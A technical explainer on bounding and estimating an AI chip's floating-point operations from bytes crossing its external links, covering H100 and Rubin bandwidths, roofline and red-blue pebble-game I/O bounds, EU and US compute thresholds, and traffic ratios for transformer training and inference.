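# Estimating an AI chip's floating-point operations from the traffic on its links

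## What crosses the edge of an AI chip, and what is being counted

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks run on. Regulators and researchers commonly measure the computing that went into an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. An outsider cannot watch these operations, because they happen inside a sealed package that holds the compute die and its memory. But data enters and leaves the package over links that an outsider could tap, and some proposals for checking on AI developers would place a monitor there. The monitor would count bytes, so the number of FLOPs would have to be estimated from a reading such as 1 terabyte (TB) crossing one chip's links in an hour.

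For the H100, an accelerator NVIDIA introduced in 2022, the byte count alone is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 3.6 × 10^18 floating-point operations in an hour. The chip performs none if it only copies a terabyte into its memory, and the maximum if it takes in its data and then computes at full speed for the whole hour. Narrowing the range also requires knowing what program ran, how much memory the chip had, or what its own counters recorded.

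### The boundaries, from the inside out

The H100's arithmetic units sit in 132 blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each block has 256 KB of registers and another 256 KB of fast memory, and all the blocks share a 50 MB level-2 (L2) cache, which keeps recently used data close to the arithmetic units (NVIDIA, 2022). The chip's 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked beside the compute die. The interface between the L2 cache and HBM is the busiest place to count bytes for the chip as a whole, and NVIDIA's H100 product page lists its bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s. Because this interface is inside the package, an outside monitor cannot reach it, and a verifier must get the byte count from counters on the chip.

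Two kinds of link cross the edge of the package. NVLink joins the accelerator to other accelerators over 18 links that each carry 25 GB/s in each direction, or 900 GB/s in total. PCIe joins it to the host, the ordinary processor that sends it programs and data, at 64 GB/s in each direction, or 128 GB/s in total. HBM can therefore move almost four times as much data per second as NVLink and 26 times as much as PCIe. A network adapter connects the server to the rest of the data centre. NVIDIA designed the H100 to work with adapters of 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 GB/s in each direction.

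NVIDIA's current accelerator, Rubin, has the same layers with larger numbers. The table compares the two, with bandwidths summed over both directions on every link. The "ridge" columns show the peak rate of arithmetic divided by each bandwidth, a ratio used in the roofline model below.

| | H100 (SXM) | Ridge, FLOPs per byte | Rubin | Ridge, FLOPs per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, dense BF16 | 989 TFLOP/s | | 4,000 TFLOP/s | |
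| L2 cache | 50 MB | | – | |
| HBM capacity | 80 GB | | 288 GB | |
| Cache to HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 19.2 TB/s | 208 |
| Package to other accelerators (NVLink) | 0.9 TB/s | 1,099 | 3 TB/s | 1,333 |
| Package to host (PCIe) | 0.128 TB/s | 7,727 | 0.256 TB/s | 15,625 |
| Server to network, per accelerator | 0.1 TB/s | 9,890 | 0.45 TB/s | 8,889 |

Most of the Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's product page for the Vera Rubin rack. The PCIe figure comes from NVIDIA's engineering post on the chip. That post doesn't give the L2 cache size, and it lists higher bandwidths for two of the interfaces, up to 22 TB/s for HBM and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. Using those bandwidths lowers the ridges to 182 and 1,111, respectively.

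A Rubin chip can also work on data stored outside its own package. NVLink-C2C joins each pair of Rubin GPUs to a host processor at 1.8 TB/s. The host has up to 1.5 TB of memory, and according to NVIDIA's overview of the platform, programs can treat this memory and the HBM as one pool. Some traffic that would stay hidden between die and HBM on an H100 can therefore show up on a link, depending on where the programmer puts the data.

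The number of bytes on a wire can also differ from the number of bytes of data. NVLink resends packets that arrive damaged, and a monitor that counts everything on the wire will count them again. The H100 can compress data in its cache and HBM, so fewer bytes may cross the HBM interface than the program handles. The switches that connect H100s can add up numbers from several accelerators on the way, which moves some of a job's additions out of the accelerator package and changes how many bytes each accelerator sends and receives. These effects are all much smaller than the main problem, which is that the number of operations per byte can take almost any value.

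### What counts as an operation

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes about 2MNK FLOPs, because each of the M × N entries in the result needs K multiplications and about K additions. AI chips spend most of their time on this operation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper on measuring how heavily its chips are used, gives the rates for one H100 multiprocessor: 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle on its matrix units (Tensor Cores) in a 16-bit format, and 256 on its ordinary arithmetic units in a 32-bit format. Multiplying 4,096 by 132 multiprocessors and a clock rate of about 1.83 GHz gives the chip's peak, 989 TFLOP/s, where a TFLOP is 10^12 FLOPs. FLOPs, a count of operations, are often confused with FLOP/s, a rate.

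NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for this format. That figure is for calculations that use sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when a matrix's zeros follow a regular pattern. The figure includes the skipped multiplications. The rate for ordinary "dense" matrices is half as high.

The peak also depends on the numeric format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. BF16, a common training format, uses 16 bits, or two bytes. An H100 runs twice as fast in the 8-bit format FP8 as in BF16. Rubin's peak ranges more widely, from 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 to 35,000 in the 4-bit format NVFP4 as used for training. Smaller formats also fit more numbers into the same traffic, since a byte holds one FP8 number but only half a BF16 number. A verifier who does not know the format is therefore uncertain about both the chip's peak speed and how many numbers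 crossed the link.

A FLOP count also depends on which operations are included. Hardware FLOPs are the operations the chip executes, while model FLOPs are those the model's mathematics requires. Hardware FLOPs are usually higher, partly because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later, and partly because of padding. Matrix units work on tiles of fixed size, so when a matrix doesn't fill its last tiles, the software adds zeros, which the chip also multiplies. Pedersen and colleagues measured this extra work on the H100 and a newer NVIDIA chip. For large matrices (4,096 or more on a side, in multiples of 128), it averaged 2–3% and reached about 9%. For matrices under 512 on a side, it could exceed 50%.

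Engineers usually report model FLOPs per second as a share of the chip's peak, a ratio called model FLOPs utilization (MFU). MFU relies on a formula for the model's arithmetic, and the formula can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54.27% when hardware counters showed 25.58%, because the software's formula had mishandled one part of the model's design. Link traffic comes from what the hardware does, so it can be used to estimate hardware FLOPs first. Converting that estimate to model FLOPs requires knowledge of the software.

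### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

The quantity that connects bytes to operations is arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs performed per byte moved across a stated boundary. If F is the number of FLOPs, Q the number of bytes and I the intensity, then

F = I × Q

by definition. The monitor supplies Q. Everything depends on I, and it varies enormously from one program to another.

Adding two long lists of BF16 numbers takes one FLOP for every six bytes of traffic, because two numbers of two bytes each come in and one goes out. A terabyte of that traffic corresponds to about 1.7 × 10^11 FLOPs. Multiplying two square N × N matrices takes 2N³ FLOPs and, if each input enters once and the result leaves once, 6N² bytes, so the intensity is N/3 FLOPs per byte. A terabyte then corresponds to 1.4 × 10^15 FLOPs with N = 4,096 and 5.5 × 10^15 with N = 16,384, which is more than thirty thousand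 times the figure for adding lists. If the chip keeps the matrices in HBM and goes on multiplying them, it does more arithmetic with no further link traffic, so the intensity at the link grows without limit while the intensity at the HBM interface stays finite. Any intensity figure therefore has to specify the boundary at which the bytes are counted.

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009), the paper that made the idea standard, counted traffic between the caches and main memory. It used the term "operational intensity" because "arithmetic intensity" then referred to traffic between processor and cache, a distinction that later usage has mostly dropped. The paper also pointed out that a program's intensity can vary. The first loading of the data sets a minimum on the traffic, and so a maximum on the intensity. A program that uses the cache badly fetches the same data repeatedly,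 which lowers its intensity. Heavier traffic can therefore be a sign of inefficient software rather than of more arithmetic.

Their roofline model limits how fast a program can run:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this gives a slope that turns into a flat roof. Bandwidth limits speed on the slope, and the chip's peak arithmetic rate limits it on the flat part. The two meet at the ridge point, which is the lowest intensity at which a program could reach full speed and equals peak divided by bandwidth. Williams and colleagues found a ridge point of about 1 FLOP per byte for a dual-core AMD processor and 4.4 for its four-core successor, which had four times the peak arithmetic rate and the same memory bandwidth. The ridge point for the H100 and its HBM is 295 FLOPs per byte.

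The same division works at any boundary that could limit a program's speed. Berkeley Lab's *Roofline on Manycore*, a set of slides on the method, lists cache, memory and PCIe traffic as separate possible limits. An H100 that drew all its data over NVLink would need to perform 1,099 FLOPs per byte to stay fully busy, and 7,727 over PCIe. For the square BF16 matrices above, those figures correspond to sides of about 3,300 and 23,200. Because these ratios are hard to reach, engineers keep data inside the package whenever they can, which makes it hard to estimate the chip's operations from its link traffic.

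Multiplying the observed bytes by the ridge point does not bound the number of FLOPs a chip performed. For 1 TB over NVLink, this gives 1.1 × 10^15 FLOPs, which is the work an H100 could do at peak in the 1.1 seconds that NVLink needs to carry a terabyte at full speed. The chip may have spent the rest of the hour computing on the same data, or it may have done no arithmetic at all. The roofline converts bytes into FLOPs only for someone who already knows the program's intensity, and even then it gives a ceiling on speed, which real programs can fall far below. On the dual-core AMD chip, a program without the right kinds of parallelism and balance of operations could reach only 2.2 billion FLOPs per second, out of a peak of 17.6 billion.

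### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

A verifier might use a byte count to support any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

Ruling out a large secret training run requires an upper bound, a statement of the form "this chip did no more than X operations". To get one from traffic, the verifier must know the highest intensity (operations per byte of traffic) that any program could have had. For arbitrary programs there is no maximum, because a chip can keep computing on data that stays inside it. For particular computations, such as matrix multiplication, theorems called I/O lower bounds give the least data a chip with a given memory must move. The verifier can use these theorems to calculate the most arithmetic the chip could have done with the observed traffic.

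A lower bound is a claim that the chip did at least Y operations. It would help to show that an operator ran a workload it claims to have run, or to prove that it went over a limit. To calculate this bound, the verifier needs the lowest possible intensity, which is zero because a chip can copy data without computing on it. Traffic therefore supports a useful lower bound only together with evidence about what the traffic was for.

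An estimate gives an approximate count of operations with a margin of error. Making one requires a reasonably good idea of the actual intensity, from the operator's declaration or from patterns in the traffic. An estimate can be very accurate if the operator is honest and worthless if the operator has changed the program to mislead the monitor, so its margin of error is meaningful only under an assumption about the operator's honesty.

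Multiplying a chip's peak rate by elapsed time gives an upper bound on its FLOPs without any traffic data. For an H100 in dense BF16, the bound is 989 × 10^12 × 3,600, or 3.56 × 10^18 FLOPs per hour, which is the top of the range given for the 1 TB question. If the chip might have been using FP8, the bound doubles. A strict version would also add the ordinary arithmetic units, which can run alongside the matrix units and contribute up to 67 TFLOP/s in a 32-bit format, about 7% of the BF16 peak. The verifier must be sure of the number of chips, their type and their maximum clock speed, but doesn't need to know anything about the program. Link monitoring is worthwhile as a way of limiting hidden work only if it improves on this bound.

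Pedersen and colleagues report that measured training MFU across a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, against the 35–50% that they say is considered healthy. At 20%, the upper bound from multiplying peak throughput by time is five times the model FLOPs; in the healthy range, it is two to three times.

### Thresholds in law

People want to count floating-point operations (FLOPs) because lawmakers have written rules in terms of them. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. The developer must then notify the Commission and take on extra duties for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the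 total. A lower figure, 10^23, helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10^26. The California law's inclusion of integer operations has some practical importance, because an H100 runs 8-bit integer arithmetic as fast as FP8.

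Proposals for international agreements use similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) survey eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and note that a threshold can be a total in FLOP or a speed in FLOP/s. Checking a speed limit mostly means counting chips and reading their specifications. Checking a limit on the total requires some record of what the chips did over time, and the methods in the survey include network and power measurements from outside the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would go further and put a "guarantee processor" on the accelerator's data path.

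For small clusters, the peak-times-time bound is enough to show that the chips stayed below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. A single H100 would need about 320 years at full speed in BF16 to reach it. In thirty days, the matrix units of a thousand H100s could do at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs in BF16, or twice that in FP8, which is still below the threshold. Ten thousand could pass it within two weeks in BF16, so for a cluster of that size the verifier has to find out what the chips were doing.

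The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a standard for how accurate the estimate should be. They let developers estimate training compute either by tracking GPU use or by calculating the operations from the model's architecture. Both PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* and Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* report that the estimate must fall within a 30% error margin. For a reported 10^25 FLOPs, that allows a true figure between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission wrote the margin for developers who know their own workloads, so it is demanding for an outsider with a link monitor. But a monitor can count bytes almost exactly, and because F = I × Q, almost all of the 30% is available for error in the intensity.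 For the square matrices above, where the intensity is N/3, the verifier would have to know the size of the matrices to within about 30%, and also that the chip had used each of them only once.

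## Theory: how much arithmetic a given amount of data movement allows

A chip with too little memory to hold its data has to fetch the same data repeatedly. I/O lower bounds are theorems that give the least data a computation must move for a given memory size. A verifier can use them in reverse to turn observed traffic into an upper bound on FLOPs. For an H100 that multiplies very large matrices and exchanges less than about 10 GB/s with the outside, this bound is tighter than peak rate times elapsed time. For other programs, including some that an operator could easily write, the theorems give no upper bound.

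### The red-blue pebble game

The model behind these theorems comes from Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*. They draw a computation as a graph in which each dot is an input or the result of one operation, and arrows run from each number to the operations that use it. A fast memory holds at most S numbers, and a slow memory has no limit. A red pebble on a dot means that the number is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. The player has four moves:

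- load: put a red pebble on a dot that has a blue one;
- store: put a blue pebble on a dot that has a red one;
- compute: put a red pebble on a dot if every dot that feeds it has a red pebble;
- delete: take any pebble away.

The game starts with blue pebbles on the inputs and ends with blue pebbles on the outputs. At most S red pebbles can be on the graph at any time. Each load or store adds one to the total, and the other moves add nothing. For a link monitor, the fast memory is everything inside the accelerator package, the slow memory is everything outside, and the total is the link traffic.

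Take the expression (a + b) × (c + d), which has three operations, and suppose the player has three red pebbles.

1. Load a and b, compute a + b, and delete the pebbles on a and b. This takes two transfers.
2. Computing c + d will need all three red pebbles, for c, d and their sum. The player therefore stores a + b and deletes its red pebble, at a cost of one transfer.
3. Load c and d, compute c + d, and delete the pebbles on c and d. This takes two more.
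4. Load a + b again, compute the product and store it, for another two.

The total is seven transfers. With a fourth red pebble, a + b could have stayed in fast memory, and the total would have been five (four inputs and one output). The arithmetic is the same either way, so the number of operations per transfer depends on both the program and the size of the fast memory.

*Red-Blue Pebbling with Multiple Processors* (Böhnlein, Papp and Yzelman, 2024) introduces the game with a larger tree of the same kind. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest number of transfers for graphs in general to within any finite factor, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So even a verifier who had the operator's entire program as a graph could not, in general, work out how little traffic it needs. The useful theorems are about computations with a regular structure,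 of which matrix multiplication is the most important for AI.

### The bound for matrix multiplication

Hong and Kung proved that when an m × k matrix is multiplied by a k × n matrix in the ordinary way, the number of transfers must grow at least in proportion to mnk/√S. They did not work out the constant, which is needed to calculate a ceiling for a real chip.

Irony and Toledo, in *Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed-Memory Matrix Multiplication*, supplied one and extended the theorem from a processor and its cache to a set of processors joined by a network, which is closer to what a link monitor measures. Their bound holds however the data is initially distributed, even if several processors hold copies. At least one of P processors must send or receive at least mnk/(4√2·P·√S) − S numbers, so the coefficient on mnk/(P√S) is about 0.18. They chose their constants to keep the proofs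 simple. According to *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (2022), the version that Irony, Toledo and Tiskin published in 2004 has a geometric proof and a coefficient of about 0.35.

The coefficient is now 2. Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2016), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, proved that a chip must read at least 2mnk/√S − 2S numbers, and Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019), in *Red-Blue Pebbling Revisited*, improved the smaller term:

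transfers ≥ 2mnk/√S + mn

Kwasniewski and colleagues' version assumes that none of the three matrices fits in local memory. They also give a schedule that comes within 0.03% of the optimum for 10 MB of fast memory, so there is almost no room for further improvement.

The proof by Smith and colleagues represents the mnk steps of the matrix product as unit cubes that fill a box. Each step multiplies one element of A by one element of B and adds the result to one element of C. The element of A depends on only two of the cube's three coordinates, so the elements of A used in a set of steps correspond to the shadow that the set's cubes cast on one face of the box. The elements of B and C correspond to the shadows on two other faces. By the Loomis–Whitney inequality, the number of cubes in the set is at most the square root of the product of the three shadows' areas. Nine elements of each matrix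 therefore allow at most √(9 × 9 × 9) = 27 steps, and a 3 × 3 × 3 block of cubes reaches that number.

Next, we divide the run into segments of R reads each, though the last may have fewer. In each segment, the chip can use the S elements it already held and the R it reads. An equal split among the three matrices allows the most work, so a segment contains at most ((S + R)/3)^(3/2) steps. Dividing mnk by this limit gives the minimum number of segments, and therefore a lower bound on reads. The argument works for any R. Earlier proofs set R = S, which gives a coefficient of at best 1.84 on mnk/√S. Smith and colleagues found that R = 2S gives the strongest bound. A segment then has at most S^(3/2) steps, so the chip must read at least 2mnk/√S − 2S elements.

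To reach the bound, a program keeps a square block of C, nearly √S on a side, in local memory. It brings in one piece of a column of A and one piece of a row of B at a time. Each pair has 2√S elements and allows S steps.

### From transfers to a ceiling on FLOPs

A product costs 2mnk FLOPs and, leaving the smaller terms aside, at least 2mnk/√S transfers. Dividing one by the other gives

FLOPs ≤ √S × elements moved

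*The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Smith and van de Geijn, 2019) uses the same ratio, √S FLOPs per transfer, as the target for efficient software. Because of the square root, a chip needs four times the memory to halve its traffic.

An H100's 80 GB of HBM holds 4 × 10^10 numbers in BF16. The square root of that is 200,000, so the ceiling is 200,000 FLOPs per number, or 100,000 per byte. A terabyte over the links therefore allows about 1.0 × 10^17 FLOPs. At its peak rate, the chip could do 3.56 × 10^18 FLOPs in an hour. If the links carried a terabyte in that hour, and the verifier knows that the chip spent it multiplying matrices that came in over the links, the byte count lowers the upper limit on its FLOPs by a factor of about 36.

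This advantage disappears as traffic rises. At 100,000 FLOPs per byte, 9.9 GB/s (36 TB in an hour) is enough to keep the chip at its peak. Above that rate, the chip's peak rate multiplied by time is the smaller of the two bounds, so measuring the traffic does not tighten the limit. 9.9 GB/s is about 15% of what the H100's PCIe link can carry in one direction and about 2% of what its NVLink connections can.

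| Boundary and format | Local memory S, in elements | Ceiling, FLOPs per byte | Traffic at which the ceiling equals the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 package, BF16 | 4.0 × 10^10 | 100,000 | 9.9 GB/s |
| H100 package, FP8 | 8.0 × 10^10 | 283,000 | 7.0 GB/s |
| Rubin package, BF16 | 1.44 × 10^11 | 190,000 | 21 GB/s |
| H100 HBM interface, BF16, L2 cache only | 2.5 × 10^7 | 2,500 | 396 GB/s |
| H100 HBM interface, BF16, all memory on the die | 5.9 × 10^7 | 3,830 | 258 GB/s |

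The ceiling on operations per byte depends on the numeric format. In FP8, the memory and each byte on the link hold twice as many numbers as in a 16-bit format, which raises the ceiling by a factor of 2.8. A verifier who doesn't know the format has to assume the smallest one the chip can use.

At the HBM interface, local memory includes only the memory on the compute die. The 50 MB L2 cache holds 25 million BF16 numbers, which gives a ceiling of 5,000 FLOPs per number, or 2,500 per byte. At its full bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, HBM would then allow 8.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 8.5 times the chip's peak. S should also include the registers and fast memory inside the multiprocessors, about another 68 MB, which raises the ceiling to 13 times the peak. Traffic at this interface therefore tightens the upper bound only when HBM runs below roughly 8–12% of its bandwidth. The ceiling at full bandwidth is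 above the peak because chip designers provide enough cache and bandwidth for large matrix products to run at full speed.

The package ceiling is also very loose for matrices of ordinary size. Multiplying the two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in the earlier example takes about 5,500 FLOPs per byte, about one-eighteenth of the ceiling of roughly 100,000. Only matrices several hundred thousand on a side come near the ceiling. A verifier who knew the matrix sizes and that the operands had come from outside the package could use the lower figure.

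### Data already in memory when the count begins

A monitor starts counting at some moment, and the chip's memory may already be full of useful data. The segment formula gives the size of this problem. With R = 0, the S elements in memory allow (S/3)^(3/2) steps, so the ceiling becomes

FLOPs ≤ √S × elements moved + 2(S/3)^(3/2)

For the H100 in BF16, this corresponds to three matrices, each about 115,000 on a side, that together fill the 80 GB. Multiplying two of them and adding the result to the third takes 3.1 × 10^15 FLOPs, or 3.1 seconds at the chip's peak rate.

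That calculation assumes that the elements of C occupy memory from the start. A more cautious calculation lets the chip create them as it goes. Smith and colleagues' bound on reads and writes together is 2mnk/√S − 3S. Inverting it gives an allowance of 3S^(3/2) FLOPs, which is 2.4 × 10^16, or 24 seconds at peak. For the hour in which 1 TB crossed the links, the ceiling rises from 1.0 × 10^17 to at most 1.24 × 10^17 FLOPs.

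The allowance applies once to a series of separate products, as long as all their operands come in over the link and all their results leave over it. The segment argument doesn't depend on which product an element belongs to. But the verifier needs a long enough window. In a one-second window, the allowance alone exceeds the number of operations the chip could perform, so the byte count has no effect on the bound.

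### Arithmetic that needs no traffic

The argument so far assumes that operands arrive over the links, but an operator can stop sending them. Suppose the chip loads two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, A and X, replaces X with the product AX, and repeats this for an hour. Each product takes 8.8 × 10^12 FLOPs, or about 9 milliseconds at peak, so the chip completes about 400,000 products, for a total of 3.56 × 10^18 FLOPs. The link traffic is 1.6 GB, from loading two matrices and sending one out. For that traffic, even the cautious ceiling is only 2.4 × 10^16 FLOPs, roughly 150 times too low.

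The theorem still holds, but it applies to each product separately. Each product starts with its operands already in memory, so the theorem gives it a new allowance of arithmetic. Over 400,000 products, these allowances add up to so much arithmetic that the bound no longer usefully limits the total. Real workloads can have a similar structure to repeated multiplication by the same matrix. For example, training a small model whose weights and data fit in 80 GB also involves a long chain of products in which each uses the results of earlier ones.

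A simple graph from pebble-game research, which Böhnlein and colleagues call the zipper, isolates the effect of fast memory size on traffic. It has two groups of d inputs and a long chain of operations, each of which uses the previous result and one of the two groups, in alternation. With 2d + 2 red pebbles, both groups stay in fast memory and the chain can run to any length without transfers. With only d + 2, the player has to swap one group for the other at every step. *The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* (Papp, Sobczyk and Yzelman, 2025) counts this as d loads per operation. Roughly doubling the memory therefore eliminates these loads.

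Recomputation is another gap in the bound, though a less worrying one. In the original pebble game, a player can delete a result and compute it again any number of times without the recomputation counting as traffic. Smith and colleagues assume that the chip never does this, and Irony and Toledo count only "useful" multiplications, those that contribute to the final result. De Stefani (2019) points out in *The I/O complexity of hybrid algorithms for square matrix multiplication* that Hong and Kung's bound holds with recomputation, so recomputing cannot bring the traffic for a product below the bound. But the chip can still carry out every multiplication a thousand times. The inverted theorem therefore limits the FLOPs that the product requires, and hardware FLOPs can be higher. This matters little to a verifier looking for hidden training, because the repeated work produces nothing new.

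A chip can also generate its own operands, for example as pseudo-random numbers computed from a short seed. Hong and Kung consider multiplying an m × n matrix by a vector, which normally takes about two FLOPs for each matrix element the chip reads, since it uses each element only once. If the chip can generate the matrix as it goes, the least traffic falls from about mn transfers to the order of mn/S. Operations per transfer can then grow in proportion to S, which for the H100 is 4 × 10^10. A monitor would face the same difficulty with a neural network that trains on data it has produced.

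The "I/O lower bounds" in these theorems are lower bounds on traffic. None of the theorems gives a lower bound on FLOPs, because a player in the pebble game can load and store the same number forever without making a compute move.

### Ceilings for other algorithms

The square-root ceiling applies to ordinary matrix multiplication. Hong and Kung show that in other computations, operations per transfer can grow differently with local memory S. They grow only with log S for the fast Fourier transform, a standard method in signal processing, and in proportion to S for one sorting network. For a certain kind of mesh, extra memory gives no benefit. The H100's memory holds 4 × 10^10 elements, so log₂ S is about 35 and √S is 200,000. Ignoring constant factors, a ceiling derived from matrix multiplication is therefore thousands of times too high for a chip running Fourier transforms and far too low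 for one running the sorting network.

Matrix multiplication itself has faster algorithms. Strassen's method uses seven half-size products where the ordinary method uses eight, and repeats this at smaller sizes, so the work grows as n^2.81 instead of n³. The least traffic is of the order of (n/√S)^2.81 × S, and De Stefani showed that bounds of this kind hold even when the chip recomputes results and mixes Strassen's method with the ordinary one. The ratio of operations to transfers is then S^0.40, about 19,000 for the H100's package, again ignoring constants. This is well under √S, so using Strassen's method does not seem to let a chip execute more operations than the ceiling allows.

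But it can finish a given product with less traffic than the ordinary theorem requires. For matrices 16 times √S on a side (80,000 at the HBM interface if S counts only the L2 cache), the traffic is proportional to 7⁴ = 2,401 rather than 16³ = 4,096, or about 41% less. A verifier estimating the product's size from traffic could therefore underestimate it. Kwasniewski and colleagues leave such algorithms out of their analysis because they are usually slower in practice.

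Attention, in which a language model compares each token with the others, is a more serious exception. It consists mainly of two matrix products in a row. In one attention head (a single unit of this operation) with 10,000 tokens and 128 numbers per token, the three inputs (queries, keys and values) and the output have 5.1 million elements in total. That is 10 MB in BF16, which fits in the H100's L2 cache. The two products take 5.1 × 10^10 FLOPs. If the inputs enter the die once and the output leaves once, the chip performs 5,000 FLOPs per byte, twice the matrix-multiplication ceiling for that cache. The allowance for data already on the die does not make up the difference when the chip processes many heads in succession, each with new inputs.

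The ceiling fails because the chip generates the second product's operands itself: the first product yields a table of 100 million scores, which the second uses immediately, so the table never has to leave the die. Writing it to HBM and reading it back would move about 40 times as much data, and the program would perform only about 125 FLOPs per byte. With longer sequences, the program can hold a block of queries and their partial outputs in local memory while the keys and values stream past. It then performs about S/128 FLOPs per element, or nearly 200,000 for the L2 cache, compared with the 5,000 that matrix multiplication allows. A verifier who applies the matrix bound to a language model could therefore set the ceiling too low, and needs a separate bound for attention.

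In the original game, an operation with many inputs needs all of them in fast memory at once, but a real program can build up a sum piece by piece. For some graphs, working this way greatly reduces the necessary traffic. Papp and colleagues prove that it does not change the known bounds for matrix multiplication, the fast Fourier transform or attention.

### Functions built to force traffic

In the programs above, the operator can trade memory for traffic. Cryptographers have tried to build functions that prevent this. In *Bandwidth Hard Functions for ASIC Resistance*, Ren and Devadas (2017) considered password hashing and cryptocurrency mining, where custom chips use far less energy per computation than ordinary processors but about the same energy per memory access. A function that requires many accesses to external memory therefore removes much of the custom chip's advantage. Ren and Devadas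 found that three existing functions (scrypt, Catena-BRG and Balloon) have this property with suitable parameters. They also found a function that needs a large memory but not much traffic.

The guarantee is weaker than someone monitoring the links would want. According to *Bandwidth-Hard Functions* by Blocki, Ren and Zhou, whoever evaluates the function must either fetch a great deal of data from memory or do far more computation. Both options use energy, so either is satisfactory for a mining chip. But a verifier who wants to count operations can't tell from low traffic alone whether the chip evaluated the function only a few times or did an unusually large number of operations.

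The guarantee also depends on the size of the local memory. *Bandwidth-Hard Functions from Random Permutations* (2022), which makes the proofs more concrete, keeps the same condition that energy use is high only if the available cache is too small. Blocki and colleagues give figures for Argon2iB, a version of the function that won a public password-hashing competition. When it fills 1 GB of memory, their bound applies only to caches of up to about 10 MB, and an H100's L2 cache is five times that size. The limit grows as the two-thirds power of the memory filled. Ignoring constants, the function would have to fill about 11 GB to force traffic out of the L2 cache and about 700 TB to force it out of a package with 80 GB of HBM. For two other designs they analysed, the limit rises almost in proportion to the memory filled, so a table somewhat larger than the HBM might be enough.

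Memory-bound functions, an older and stricter family, require many memory accesses however much the evaluator computes. A byte count would put a firm limit on how many times a chip had evaluated such a function. Between evaluations, though, the chip could run any other program on data it already held, so the count would not limit its other computation.

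## Calculation: operations per byte in language-model training and inference

A verifier who knows how an operator has spread a language model over its accelerators can calculate the FLOPs per link byte, whereas the theorems gave only an upper bound. The result depends more on the layout than on the model. A byte on a link can correspond to about 3,500 FLOPs in one common layout and about 35 billion in another.

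### What the calculations assume

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of similar layers. Between layers, a token is a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden size. A standard layer has about 12h² parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This count comes from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), an NVIDIA-led paper that also gives several of the traffic formulas below. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model forward takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter and takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass. A layer therefore performs about 24h² FLOPs per token in inference and 72h² in training.

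The calculations assume that numbers are sent in BF16, at two bytes each, and that the software does not recompute anything. They count each byte once, at the accelerator that sends it. They leave out protocol overhead, which *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, puts at roughly 5–10% for large PCIe transfers and often a few percent on the network between servers.

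They also leave out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. For a sequence of s tokens, Narayanan and colleagues' formula adds a fraction s/(6h) to the arithmetic. With h = 8,192, that is 4% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 267% for sequences of 131,072, or about half as much if the software skips comparisons with later tokens. This extra arithmetic adds no link traffic unless the operator splits individual sequences across accelerators. A verifier therefore needs to know the sequence length for long-context work but can ignore it for short sequences.

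### Models that fit on one accelerator

If one accelerator's memory holds the whole model, only tokens need to cross the links. Software commonly stores a token as a 4-byte integer. A model with 70 billion parameters performs 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, or 3.5 × 10^10 FLOPs per byte of traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of 128,000, and expect that compression could bring this below one bit. At one bit per token, the ratio is about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOPs per byte.

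These figures are more than 100,000 times the matrix-multiplication ceilings for the H100 package, because the model's weights (its parameters) are in memory before the tokens arrive. Loading the weights does use the links. A 70-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format takes up 70 GB, which fits in an H100's memory. If the chip then reads prompts for an hour at 40% of its FP8 peak, it processes about 20 million tokens, which total 81 MB. Nearly all the bytes counted are therefore weights, and the count would barely change if the chip processed no tokens.

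Training a model on a single accelerator takes 6 FLOPs per parameter for each 4-byte token, or 1.5P FLOPs per byte for a model with P parameters. For 3 billion parameters, that is 4.5 × 10^9 FLOPs per byte. Larger models need several accelerators, and the ratio then depends on how the operator divides the work among them.

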